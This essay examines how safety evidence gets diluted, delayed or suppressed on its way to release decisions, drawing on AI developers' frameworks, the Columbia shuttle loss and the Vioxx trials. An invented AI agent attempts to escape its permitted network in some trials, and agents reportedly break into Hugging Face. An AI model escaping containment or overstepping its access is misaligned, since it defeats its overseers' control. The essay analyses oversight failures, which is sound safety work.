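# How weakened safety evidence can leave a release report or vote looking favourable

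## How does safety evidence become a decision to release?

An organisation makes a release decision when it moves a product that could do serious harm from testing into use. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and space agencies have made such decisions for decades, and the companies that build the largest AI models now make them several times a year. Decision-makers read a release report, which sums up the safety evidence for them or for the public, and rarely look at the test results themselves. They then approve or refuse the release, sometimes by a vote.

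Someone has to summarise the test results, because no chief executive can read ten thousand test logs. But each round of summary can weaken or omit a warning, so tests that should have stopped the release can lead to a favourable report even if nobody falsifies a number.

### One test result on its way up

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer has built a model that works as an agent, meaning it carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developer wants to know whether the model stays inside its assigned part of the network, so a test team runs 200 trials. The model tries to get out in 12 of them.

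At this point the evidence is 200 logs, and the testers can open any of them. Neither the testers nor anyone further up can recover what the logging software failed to capture.

An analyst reads the logs and decides that five of the 12 attempts came from a fault in the test setup, which made an outside server look like part of the permitted network. She drops those five trials, leaving 7 attempts in 195 trials, or 3.6%. She also notices that all seven occurred in the 40 longest tasks, a rate of 17.5%. With only 40 trials, the true rate for long tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to about 32%. She puts all of this in a two-page note. She may well be right about the five trials, but anyone relying on the note would have to reopen the logs to check.

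In practice, analysts lose things at this step without meaning to. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or lacked key details. The team acknowledged this weakness in its report, so readers could at least allow for it.

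In the invented case, a colleague compiles the analyst's note and thirty others into the release report, with room for only one line each. For this test, he writes that the model tried to leave its network in under 4% of trials. The line is accurate, but it omits the range of uncertainty and doesn't mention the long tasks, which are what customers want the model for. He still has the note and can phone the analyst.

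The committee gets the release report a few days before it meets. Its members could ask for the note, or even the logs, but "under 4%" gives them no reason to. They recommend release. The signatory, usually a senior executive, gets that recommendation with a page of reasons, which may no longer include the network test. Finally, the developer publishes a version without the security details, writing that the model "rarely" tried to leave. Members of the public can't get any of the earlier records.

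The analyst knows that the model tried to break out in more than one in six of the long tasks. The signatory may not know that anyone tested for this, even though nobody along the way wrote anything false.

Some developers let more of their staff see the evidence behind a release decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows any employee to ask for a summary of the test results and of the review panel's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shares its final unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why it accepts that level. Both arrangements are useful, but they give staff a summary or a finished report rather than the underlying logs.

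In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to show four outside research groups some of its original material, including saved versions of models, evaluation data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information from one of the groups, Apollo Research, on security or intellectual property grounds, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Under terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

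### Holds, waivers and the burden of proof

The committee in the invented case could instead have recommended a hold, which is a decision not to release until the developer meets a stated condition. Some organisations commit in advance to a hold criterion, which is a result that requires a hold. Suppose the criterion was a rate of escape attempts above 10%. The rate on long tasks, 17.5%, would meet it, but the overall rate, 3.6%, would not. The colleague who chose which figure to put in the report would therefore also have decided whether the criterion was met, probably without noticing.

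OpenAI has something close to hold criteria. For its automated tests it sets "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance which suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Crossing one doesn't stop a release by itself, because the review panel weighs the score alongside other evidence, including any doubts about the test. A firmer rule applies once OpenAI judges that a model has "High" capability in, for instance, biology. It may not then deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it needs such safeguards during development as well. Astra was the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of September 2026.

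A sign-off is a named person's formal approval of a release, or of one part of the evidence for it. A waiver is formal permission to proceed although the product fails a stated requirement. Waivers can be justified, because some requirements are outdated or impossible to meet, but a requirement that managers waive every time no longer restricts releases. OpenAI has a provision that resembles a waiver, which allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce it, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. Unlike a waiver, this provision changes the requirement instead of excusing one product from it.

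The evidence is often unclear, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The default is either to release the product unless someone shows it is unsafe (the permissive rule) or to hold it unless someone shows it is safe (the cautious rule). The analyst's range of 9% to 32% includes values above and below the 10% criterion, so the 40 trials don't prove that the rate is on either side of it. An executive could therefore release the product under the permissive rule but would have to hold it under the cautious one.

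Developers have differed on what to do when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated such models as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. OpenAI applied that reasoning to Astra in August 2026, some weeks before it had firmer results, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model harmless, but only on the question of how capable it is. Whether the safeguards suffice is a separate judgement. Anthropic leaned the other way with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next safety level for automated AI research, and the company released it on the basis of a survey of its own employees. Thezvi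 thought the release itself was probably fine but the procedure was broken.

### Who prepares, reviews and approves an AI release

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on each covered model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If a model may need safeguards, they also compile a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and any notable limits of the information. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions.

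The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board may reverse that decision, and its safety committee can review the decision and require reports. The chief executive also appoints the advisory group's members and may decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster".

Parts of this process have been changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to the public. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework,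 every Capabilities Report went to the group, and it is hard to tell from the newer wording whether the group now sees fewer cases.

Accounts differ on who prepares the safety evidence at OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had spread its preparedness team's work across other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk area all report to its head of safety. On either account, the testers work for the company that wants to release the model, which is the normal arrangement. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still takes place in-house.

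OpenAI's evidence goes into several release reports. Besides the two internal ones, the company writes a Model Report to meet Californian and European rules, and it publishes a system card, the public report that accompanies a model's release. It may redact or summarise what it publishes. It also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called them an "aspirational north star", but by November OpenAI listed them among the processes it had introduced.

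Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. Company experts draft the risk report, and colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then approve the report and decide what to do about deployment. They send the report, the decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after they have made that decision.

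The order changes only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

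### Dilution, delay and suppression

Unfavourable evidence can fail to stop a release in three ways: it is missing from the file, it is added only after the decision, or it is in the file at the time and the deciders approve the release anyway.

| | In the file? | There at the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Yes | Yes |
| Delay | Yes | No |
| Suppression | No | No |

Dilution means that the report includes the evidence in a form that makes it look weaker than it is. Reporting the 17.5% as "under 4%" is an example, and it was innocent if the compiler averaged the trials to save space. It would be deliberate if a manager had seen both figures and asked for the average because it would stay under the hold criterion, but the committee would read the same line in either case.

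Evidence is delayed when it exists or could exist, but reaches the decision-makers after they have decided. An ordinary timetable can cause an innocent delay. Anthropic sends a risk report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. Its executives have normally approved the report by then. The company says it wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust conduct theirs. A delay would be deliberate if a manager had a bad result on Monday, knew the committee was meeting on Tuesday, and waited until Wednesday to circulate the result.

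Suppression covers evidence that someone keeps from the deciders or the public, and evidence that someone chooses not to gather. Either kind can be innocent. An engineer might restrict access to a result because it contains instructions for growing a pathogen, without realising that half the committee lacks permission to open the folder. A team might skip an expensive test because it believes a cheaper one covers the same danger. But a team leader who cancels a test because a bad result would force a hold has suppressed evidence on purpose.

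Whether evidence is complete or suppressed also depends on the audience. A committee may have the full result while the public gets a blacked-out paragraph.

### The false reassurance rate

Each of these failures raises the false reassurance rate, the probability that an unsafe system receives a favourable report or vote. Statisticians would call this a false negative rate. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists six neglected problems with developers' safety policies, including the lack of ways to hold developers accountable for false negatives.

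Three numbers determine how much danger remains after a favourable report. Call the share of systems that are unsafe *p*, the share of safe systems that get a favourable report *s*, and the false reassurance rate *f*. Then:

chance of danger after a favourable report = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Suppose that one system in ten is unsafe and that 95% of safe systems get a favourable report. Nobody has measured these figures, which were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe, and 855 of those get a favourable report. The other 100 are unsafe, and if the false reassurance rate is 20%, 20 of them get a favourable report too. So 20 of the 875 favourable reports are wrong, and a system with a favourable report has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

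If dilution, delay and suppression push the false reassurance rate up to 80%, 80 of the 935 favourable reports are for unsafe systems. A system with a favourable report then has an 8.6% chance of being unsafe, compared with the 10% a reader would have assumed without the report. At a rate of 95%, safe and unsafe systems would get favourable reports equally often, so reading one would leave the estimate at 10%.

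The reader sees the same report whether the rate is 20% or 80%. Counting favourable reports across releases helps only a little, because their share rises from 87.5% to 93.5%, and detecting that difference with any confidence would take hundreds of releases.

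## How can a report contain the warning and still read as favourable?

A diluted report omits nothing, so a reader who worked through every page could find the warning. Few readers do, because someone they trust has already drawn the conclusion for them. In *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958), March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption". One person draws a conclusion from the evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The next person can no longer judge the evidence, only how far to trust the sender.

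The doubts left out can be large. If a conclusion rests on three independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is only about even (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The analyst may know this, but a manager who hears "we think it's fine" can't tell whether the analyst is 51% sure or 99% sure.

### The foam strike on Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is unusually well documented because investigators recovered the e-mails, slides and meeting tapes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) gives their explanation, and Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification* reprints their day-by-day account of the flight.

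Columbia took off on 16 January with seven astronauts aboard. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing.

Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. Over a holiday weekend, Boeing's analysts estimated that the foam had a volume of up to 1,920 cubic inches and had hit the wing at about 500 miles an hour. They then used Crater, a mathematical model for estimating how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Engineers had calibrated Crater on pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The foam was 640 times that size by the team's estimate, and about 400 times by the investigators' later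 estimate.

Crater predicted that the foam would have gone deeper than the tile was thick, exposing the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this warning because Crater had overstated the damage in earlier tests and its equation left out the tile's tougher lower layer. But the earlier tests used small pieces, so they couldn't show whether Crater would also overstate the damage from something hundreds of times larger.

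The panels on the front edge of the wing were made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. The team used a similar formula for these, based on tests with ice. By that formula, debris arriving at more than 15 degrees would break through, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uneasy about this, but nobody analysed the panels further.

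The engineers wanted a photograph of the wing, which the US military might have been able to take while Columbia was in orbit. They made three requests in the first six days. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the committee in charge of the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. They said they didn't, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to Spaceflight Now's reprint of the investigators' account, Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team itself.

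The team then learned that it had to show a "mandatory" need for the images. That meant proving that the wing might be badly damaged, which was what it needed the images to find out. The Board observed that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by requiring the worried engineers to show that the flight was unsafe. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. On 23 January the team dropped a slide about the images from its presentation.

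The next morning, engineers presented the team's findings to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight. They stressed how much they didn't know, and concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight. That is weaker than concluding that there was no danger, but the two are easy to confuse when someone repeats them aloud.

One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Engineers call an estimate conservative when it errs on the side of caution, so a hurried reader would have taken the title as good news. The warning that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" was near the bottom, several levels down in the bullet points. The two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, were listed below it, and readers had to work out for themselves that one was 640 times the other.

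An hour later, McCormack summarised the 40-minute briefing for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, from memory or notes and without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. But he described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and, according to the transcript, never mentioned that they had used it far outside its tested range, which undermined the whole calculation.

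Ham restated the conclusion in her own words, saying that there would be no burn-through and therefore no catastrophic damage, so at most some tiles would need replacing after landing. Nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis. Ham and a colleague signed minutes that did not mention the foam strike, so anyone who relied on them would not have known that the committee had discussed it.

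Even among engineers, bad news sometimes reached fewer people than good news. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. According to Spaceflight Now's reprint, he shared his favourable results with a wide group, including Rocha, but shared the most unfavourable scenarios only with his own managers and a few selected engineers.

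Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing everyone aboard. The Board found that the foam had critically damaged the front edge of the left wing and that Crater was inadequate for judging such damage, according to the findings published by Spaceflight Now. Warwick reported in Flight International that investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at one of the carbon panels in July 2003 and punched a hole 16 inches across, which surprised even the testers. During the flight, the engineers had spent most of their effort on the tiles.

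### How much did the slide matter?

The best-known criticism of the slide is in Edward Tufte's *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*. Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, counted six levels of headings and bullets for only 11 short sentences. He pointed out that "conservatism" in the slide's title referred to the choice of models, not the predicted damage. He suggested that a better title would have stated the "Irrelevance of Two Models". The engineers also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a calibration test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

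The Board reprinted his analysis and agreed that a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it concerned a life-threatening situation. During the Board's inquiry, NASA officials had also repeatedly given it slides instead of technical reports.

Other writers thought Tufte was blaming the wrong thing. Design Observer (2003) complained that he "again wants to blame bad information design", as he had after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. A contributor to Indezine, a website about presentations, called the slide "only a mirror" of NASA's culture.

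The timeline mostly supports them. On 17 January, before the analysis had started, managers were telling engineers that there was no rush. On 21 January, Ham told her committee that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage during the flight. When the committee discussed the findings three days later, McCormack didn't show the slide. The engineers who knew the slide's caveats best still accepted its conclusion, so a perfectly designed slide would have presented the same mistaken judgement more clearly. On 27 January a manager called several of these engineers together and asked whether they agreed that there was no danger to the flight. All of them said yes, although they knew that most of their colleagues still wanted the photographs.

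Tufte concedes much of this. In his essay, he mentions "several intellectual failures in engineering analysis" before discussing the format of the slides. He later named such failures as a major factor in both shuttle losses in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*.

So the layout was probably a minor cause. It may still have mattered between McCormack's seven o'clock briefing and his eight o'clock summary. If the title had been "Model never tested on debris this large", he would have found it harder to leave that fact out of the summary. This is a guess, and Ham might have reached the same conclusion anyway, but the committee would at least have had an obvious question to ask if it had heard this.

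### Four ways to soften a true finding

Dilution usually involves averaging, relabelling, a change of comparison, or a caveat that ends up a long way from its claim.

Averaging turned 17.5% into "under 4%" in the network test, and the gap can be much wider. In another invented example, a team runs 50 severe tests and 1,950 mild ones.

| Tests | Number run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
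| Severe | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Mild | 1,950 | 10 | 0.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 16 | 0.8% |

If the team reports only the bottom row, its readers see a failure rate of 0.8% for a product that fails about one severe test in eight. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = *w* × severe rate + (1 − *w*) × mild rate

Here *w* is the share of tests that are severe, in this case 2.5%. The people who planned the tests chose that share, and it may be unrelated to how customers will use the product. If a fifth of real use is severe, the product will fail about 2.8% of the time, more than three times the reported rate. The team could also lower the reported rate by adding mild tests, without improving the product. With 10,000 mild tests and the same failure rates for mild and severe tests, the reported rate would fall below 0.6%.

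With only 50 severe tests, the true severe rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. The overall rate comes from 2,000 tests, so its range is much narrower, roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. A reader who checks the margins of error will therefore be more confident in the overall rate, even though it is less useful. An average is a fair summary only when the mix of tests resembles real use, or when the severe and mild rates are about the same.

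Relabelling an event keeps it in the records but classes it as less serious. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, another shuttle's fuel tank lost foam from the same part that later shed foam on Columbia, and the foam hit a booster rocket. NASA had previously classed each such loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly". The Board found that managers gave this one the lower status of an "action" item. NASA had made similar downgrades before it lost Challenger.

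The lower grade made it easier for NASA to keep to its schedule, because its rules required it to resolve serious problems before the next flight. Staff also entered foam strikes in the main problem database only if managers had declared them anomalies, so anyone who later searched it for a trend would have found fewer strikes than had occurred. When managers reviewed Columbia's readiness to fly, nobody brought up the October strike. Ham called the reasoning behind the earlier decision to keep flying "lousy", but she looked it up only after foam had hit Columbia.

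A downgrade can be justified if engineers have fixed the fault or learned that it is harmless. Here they had done neither, and they still didn't know why the foam was coming off.

A report can make a result look normal by comparing it with a more convenient case. NASA used "in-family" for events within its past experience and "out-of-family" for those outside it. A contractor's manager first classed the foam strike on Columbia as out-of-family, which called for a careful investigation. Within days, staff were noting that the foam was about the same size as the piece that had come off in October, and by 22 January a NASA safety official had heard that the strike was in-family. The sizes were similar, but the October foam had hit a booster, while Columbia's had hit the wing, which had to survive re-entry. According to the investigators' account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, mission managers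 did not examine this difference.

AI developers can make a worrying result read as favourable by choosing which model to compare a new one with. Suppose, in another invented case, that a new model gives dangerous help in 8% of tests, while the developer's last model did so in 3% and a leading competitor's model in 11%. The report could accurately describe the new model as "safer than a leading competitor's" or "more than twice as bad as its predecessor", and a committee could easily take a different view of the release depending on which description it reads.

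Moving a caveat away from its claim makes a report look more favourable because people read and quote the claim on its own. The Columbia slide put the two at opposite ends of a single page, and a long report can put them much further apart. An AI developer might write on page 2 that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, and on page 140 that every request was in English. The developer could point to page 140 to show that it disclosed the limitation, but the committee's summary, the press coverage and the sales material will all draw on page 2. Real system cards also contain some softening of this general kind, though each case needs checking.

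A writer can combine all four by putting the severe failures into the average, calling the remaining incidents "minor", comparing the product with an older and worse one, and explaining in the appendix how the team chose its tests. Each decision might be defensible on its own, which makes it hard for a reviewer to object to the report as a whole.

### Spin in medical research

Medicine has the best evidence on how often experts write this way. A randomised trial usually has a primary outcome, the measure its designers chose in advance as the main test of the treatment. If chance could easily explain the difference between the treated and untreated groups, statisticians call the result non-significant. Such a result leaves open whether the treatment works.

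Researchers use the word "spin" for writing up a trial like this so that the treatment sounds effective. The definition in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* (2019) includes unintentional cases, which is sensible because a reader usually can't tell what the authors intended.

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues carried out the first systematic survey of spin in 2010. They looked at randomised trials with non-significant results, and more than half of the reports had misleading conclusions, according to *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* (2025). In later surveys, rates varied by specialty. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) covered 93 heart trials and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. In 28% of the abstracts, every section contained spin.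 *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022) found spin in 33% of abstracts and 40% of main texts for trials in leading obstetrics journals.

Some of the variation probably comes from differences in how the people counting decide when a hopeful sentence becomes misleading. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) notes that this isn't always straightforward. The percentages also apply only to trials with disappointing main results, so they don't mean that half of all medical abstracts are misleading.

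Much of the spin found in these surveys involves shifting attention to a different comparison. In 14% of the heart-trial abstracts, the results section emphasised a secondary outcome that happened to be statistically significant, and in 11% it emphasised a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit. If a trial has 20 secondary outcomes and the treatment does nothing, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

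Boutron's classification also includes conclusions based on changes within one group. For example, an author might write that patients on a new painkiller improved by 30%, when patients on a placebo improved by 28%. The 30% is accurate and sounds impressive, but it doesn't show how much better the painkiller worked than the placebo, which is what the trial was designed to test.

These surveys measure how often spin occurs, but not whether it misleads readers. Boutron and colleagues tested that in a randomised experiment published in 2014. They gave clinicians abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results, either with spin or rewritten to remove it. Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment as more beneficial, although the difference was modest. Because the versions were assigned at random, the wording probably caused the difference.

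### Would an expert committee be fooled?

The experiment is relevant to release decisions because its subjects were professionals reading about their own field, and their expertise didn't fully protect them from spin. Policymakers also rely heavily on abstracts, so *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* suggests that spin may influence treatment guidelines. That suggestion concerns guideline panels, though, and neither Boutron's experiment nor the surveys tested a committee.

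There are reasons to expect a committee to do better than a clinician in an experiment, who reads one abstract alone and whose rating doesn't affect any patient's treatment. Committee members have more at stake, and they can question the people who wrote the report, ask for the underlying data and consult colleagues with different training. If one member asks how many of the tests were severe, that can correct the averaging for the whole committee.

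Other differences make a committee's job harder. A medical abstract normally gives the result for the primary outcome somewhere, even if the conclusion avoids it, so a trained reader can spot the mismatch. In a safety report, the people under scrutiny may have chosen both the main measure and the summary, and the committee may have no earlier plan to compare them with. Committee members may also fail to use their right to ask questions. The managers on Ham's committee could have asked for the team's charts or a technical paper, but none did.

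A modest shift in opinion will not change most votes, but it can when members are already close to undecided between release and hold, which is most likely when the evidence is mixed. Adding members doesn't solve this. A group can do better than one person when its members make different mistakes, because some cancel out, but members who all rely on the same softened summary are likely to err in the same direction. Twelve of them may be no better protected than three unless somebody has looked at the original results.

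## What happens when the evidence arrives after the decision?

A committee that checks every original result can still approve an unsafe product if the worst results arrive after it votes. The delay can be bad luck, but people can also cause it through their decisions about when to stop counting, how long to test, whether to order another study or when a hold takes effect.

The remedy depends on why the evidence is late. If a data cut-off falls just before some bad events, one added sentence can report them. If a test is too short to show slow failures, nobody has the missing evidence yet, and only a longer or better test will produce it. When managers commission a study instead of acting, or negotiate a later date for a hold, they already have a warning and are choosing to run the risk while they wait.

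### The heart attacks after the cut-off

The American drug company Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. Those on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems, and the New England Journal of Medicine published the results in November 2000.

In a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, the cut-off date for heart problems fell before the one for stomach problems, by a month according to CMAJ (2006), a Canadian medical journal. Three patients, all on Vioxx, had heart attacks between the two dates, and the article reporting the trial left them out. It gave percentages based on 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, without stating those counts, when the full count was 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

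In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), calculated the risks with and without the three patients. They also looked separately at the roughly 96% of trial patients who had no medical reason to take protective aspirin.

| Heart attacks | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, three left out | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.4 to 17.4 |
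| All patients, full count | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.7 to 20.1 |
| No need for aspirin, three left out | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.6 to 10.0 |
| No need for aspirin, full count | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.9 to 12.8 |

Including the three omitted heart attacks raised the overall rate among Vioxx patients only slightly, from about 7.3 to 7.4 per 1,000 patient-years. The relative risk rose mainly because nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in the extra month. The omission mattered more for patients who did not need aspirin, because all three cases were in that group. The article's conclusion that these patients differed in risk from those who needed aspirin was misleading, according to the editors.

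Even the incomplete figures showed a fourfold difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) points out that people put this down to naproxen protecting the heart, not to Vioxx harming it. The early cut-off somewhat weakened a visible warning, but the favourable explanation probably did more than the cut-off to reassure readers.

At least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks in time to include them. Curfman and colleagues cite a memo dated 5 July 2000, at least two weeks before the authors submitted the first of two revisions. Merck told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about them in August, according to a timeline in CMAJ, so the regulator had the full count before publication. Doctors who relied on the journal had to wait until the FDA posted a review in February 2001, as the public does when an AI developer releases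 a model before publishing its system card.

The editors saw the extra heart attacks in 2001 but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late. They changed their minds in November 2005, when they saw the memo, which had come out in a lawsuit. They then published their expression of concern and asked for a correction.

The authors who didn't work for Merck refused. Claire Bombardier, who led the trial, told CMAJ that Merck had fixed the earlier date before the three heart attacks happened, so that it could have the cases reviewed and still meet its deadlines. Her co-author Thomas Schnitzer, interviewed in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006), said that researchers must not change the rules of a trial afterwards and that a fourfold risk and a fivefold risk are essentially the same.

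They have a point, because fixing the cut-off date in advance stops researchers from choosing the most flattering one after seeing the results. But their accounts differ on who chose the date. Bombardier said Merck did, while Schnitzer said it was the trial's independent safety monitoring board. Schnitzer also put the gap at about two weeks, but the editors' figures fit a month much better. They add about 383 patient-years to each group, which some 4,000 patients would need nearly five weeks to accumulate.

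According to Bombardier, the monitoring board noticed a trend in heart problems only weeks before the trial closed, and Merck chose the date while trying to comply with the board's recommendations. "In advance" therefore seems to mean before the three heart attacks, not before the trial.

The authors could have kept the planned analysis and added a sentence about the later cases. The editors also complained that nobody had told them about the two dates, since readers can't allow for a cut-off they don't know about.

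### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested Vioxx against Alzheimer's disease. By April 2001 it had finished one trial, protocol 091, and was still running a longer one, protocol 078. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses Merck's internal documents to trace how the company reported deaths in these trials. Kronmal had obtained the documents while working for a lawyer who was suing over the drug.

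On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician combined the two trials and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx, compared with 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, the death rate on Vioxx was about three times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.55 to 5.77. In July Merck sent the FDA a safety update that reported 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and concluded that the deaths didn't point to a specific increase in risk.

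The two sets of figures differ because Merck counted deaths differently. The statistician used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group the trial assigned them to, even if they later stop taking the drug. For protocol 078, the July figures included a patient's death only if it occurred during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose.

An "on-treatment" count like this can be better if a drug harms people only while they take it, because later deaths then add noise. It understates the danger if the harm persists, or if people stop taking the drug because it is making them ill. In the published results of protocol 078, another 17 patients in the Vioxx group and 5 in the placebo group died after the treatment period. Eleven of the 17 died more than 48 weeks after stopping, when it is harder to attribute a death to the drug. That gives Merck some reason to prefer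 the on-treatment count, but no reason to send the FDA only that count.

The FDA noticed an excess of deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked whether the safety monitoring board for protocol 078 knew about the deaths in the other trial, and whether it had considered the ethics of continuing. Merck replied that the trial had no such board. Merck hadn't told the ethics committees at the trial sites either, because it didn't believe there was a safety problem, and it described the differences as "most consistent with chance fluctuations".

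Merck's own slides for a meeting that November make this reply hard to defend. Across three Alzheimer's trials, they showed that the risk of death on Vioxx was about two and a half times the risk on placebo, whichever way Merck counted. In the on-treatment count, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time.

Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, Vioxx had by then carried a warning about heart risks for about a year, so the FDA had settled that warning without seeing the threefold estimate. Protocol 078 continued for about two years after the statistician's memo, and another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. A difference of eight deaths could easily be chance on its own. Psaty and Kronmal believe a monitoring board would have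 stopped the trial early, given the deaths and signs that Vioxx was making Alzheimer's disease more likely.

According to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*, a lawyer for Merck called these "allegations that have been made and rebutted in the litigation" and noted that the company had later submitted the revised data. The FDA received that data in 2003, so it couldn't use it in 2001. Merck was suppressing the analysis until it gave the FDA the data, after which its conduct amounted to delay.

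### What a short test can't show

Merck won approval for Vioxx with trials lasting three to six months, in patients at low risk of heart disease. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a longer trial, APPROVe, showed that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo after 18 months of treatment. When an FDA advisory committee voted on the drug in 2005, it had been off the market for months.

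In the final analysis of APPROVe, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, the relative risk didn't change much over time, and the data fitted an early rise in risk. The 18 months therefore don't necessarily mean that the harm was slow to develop, and the approval trials may have been too small as well as too short. These are separate weaknesses, and their effects are calculated differently.

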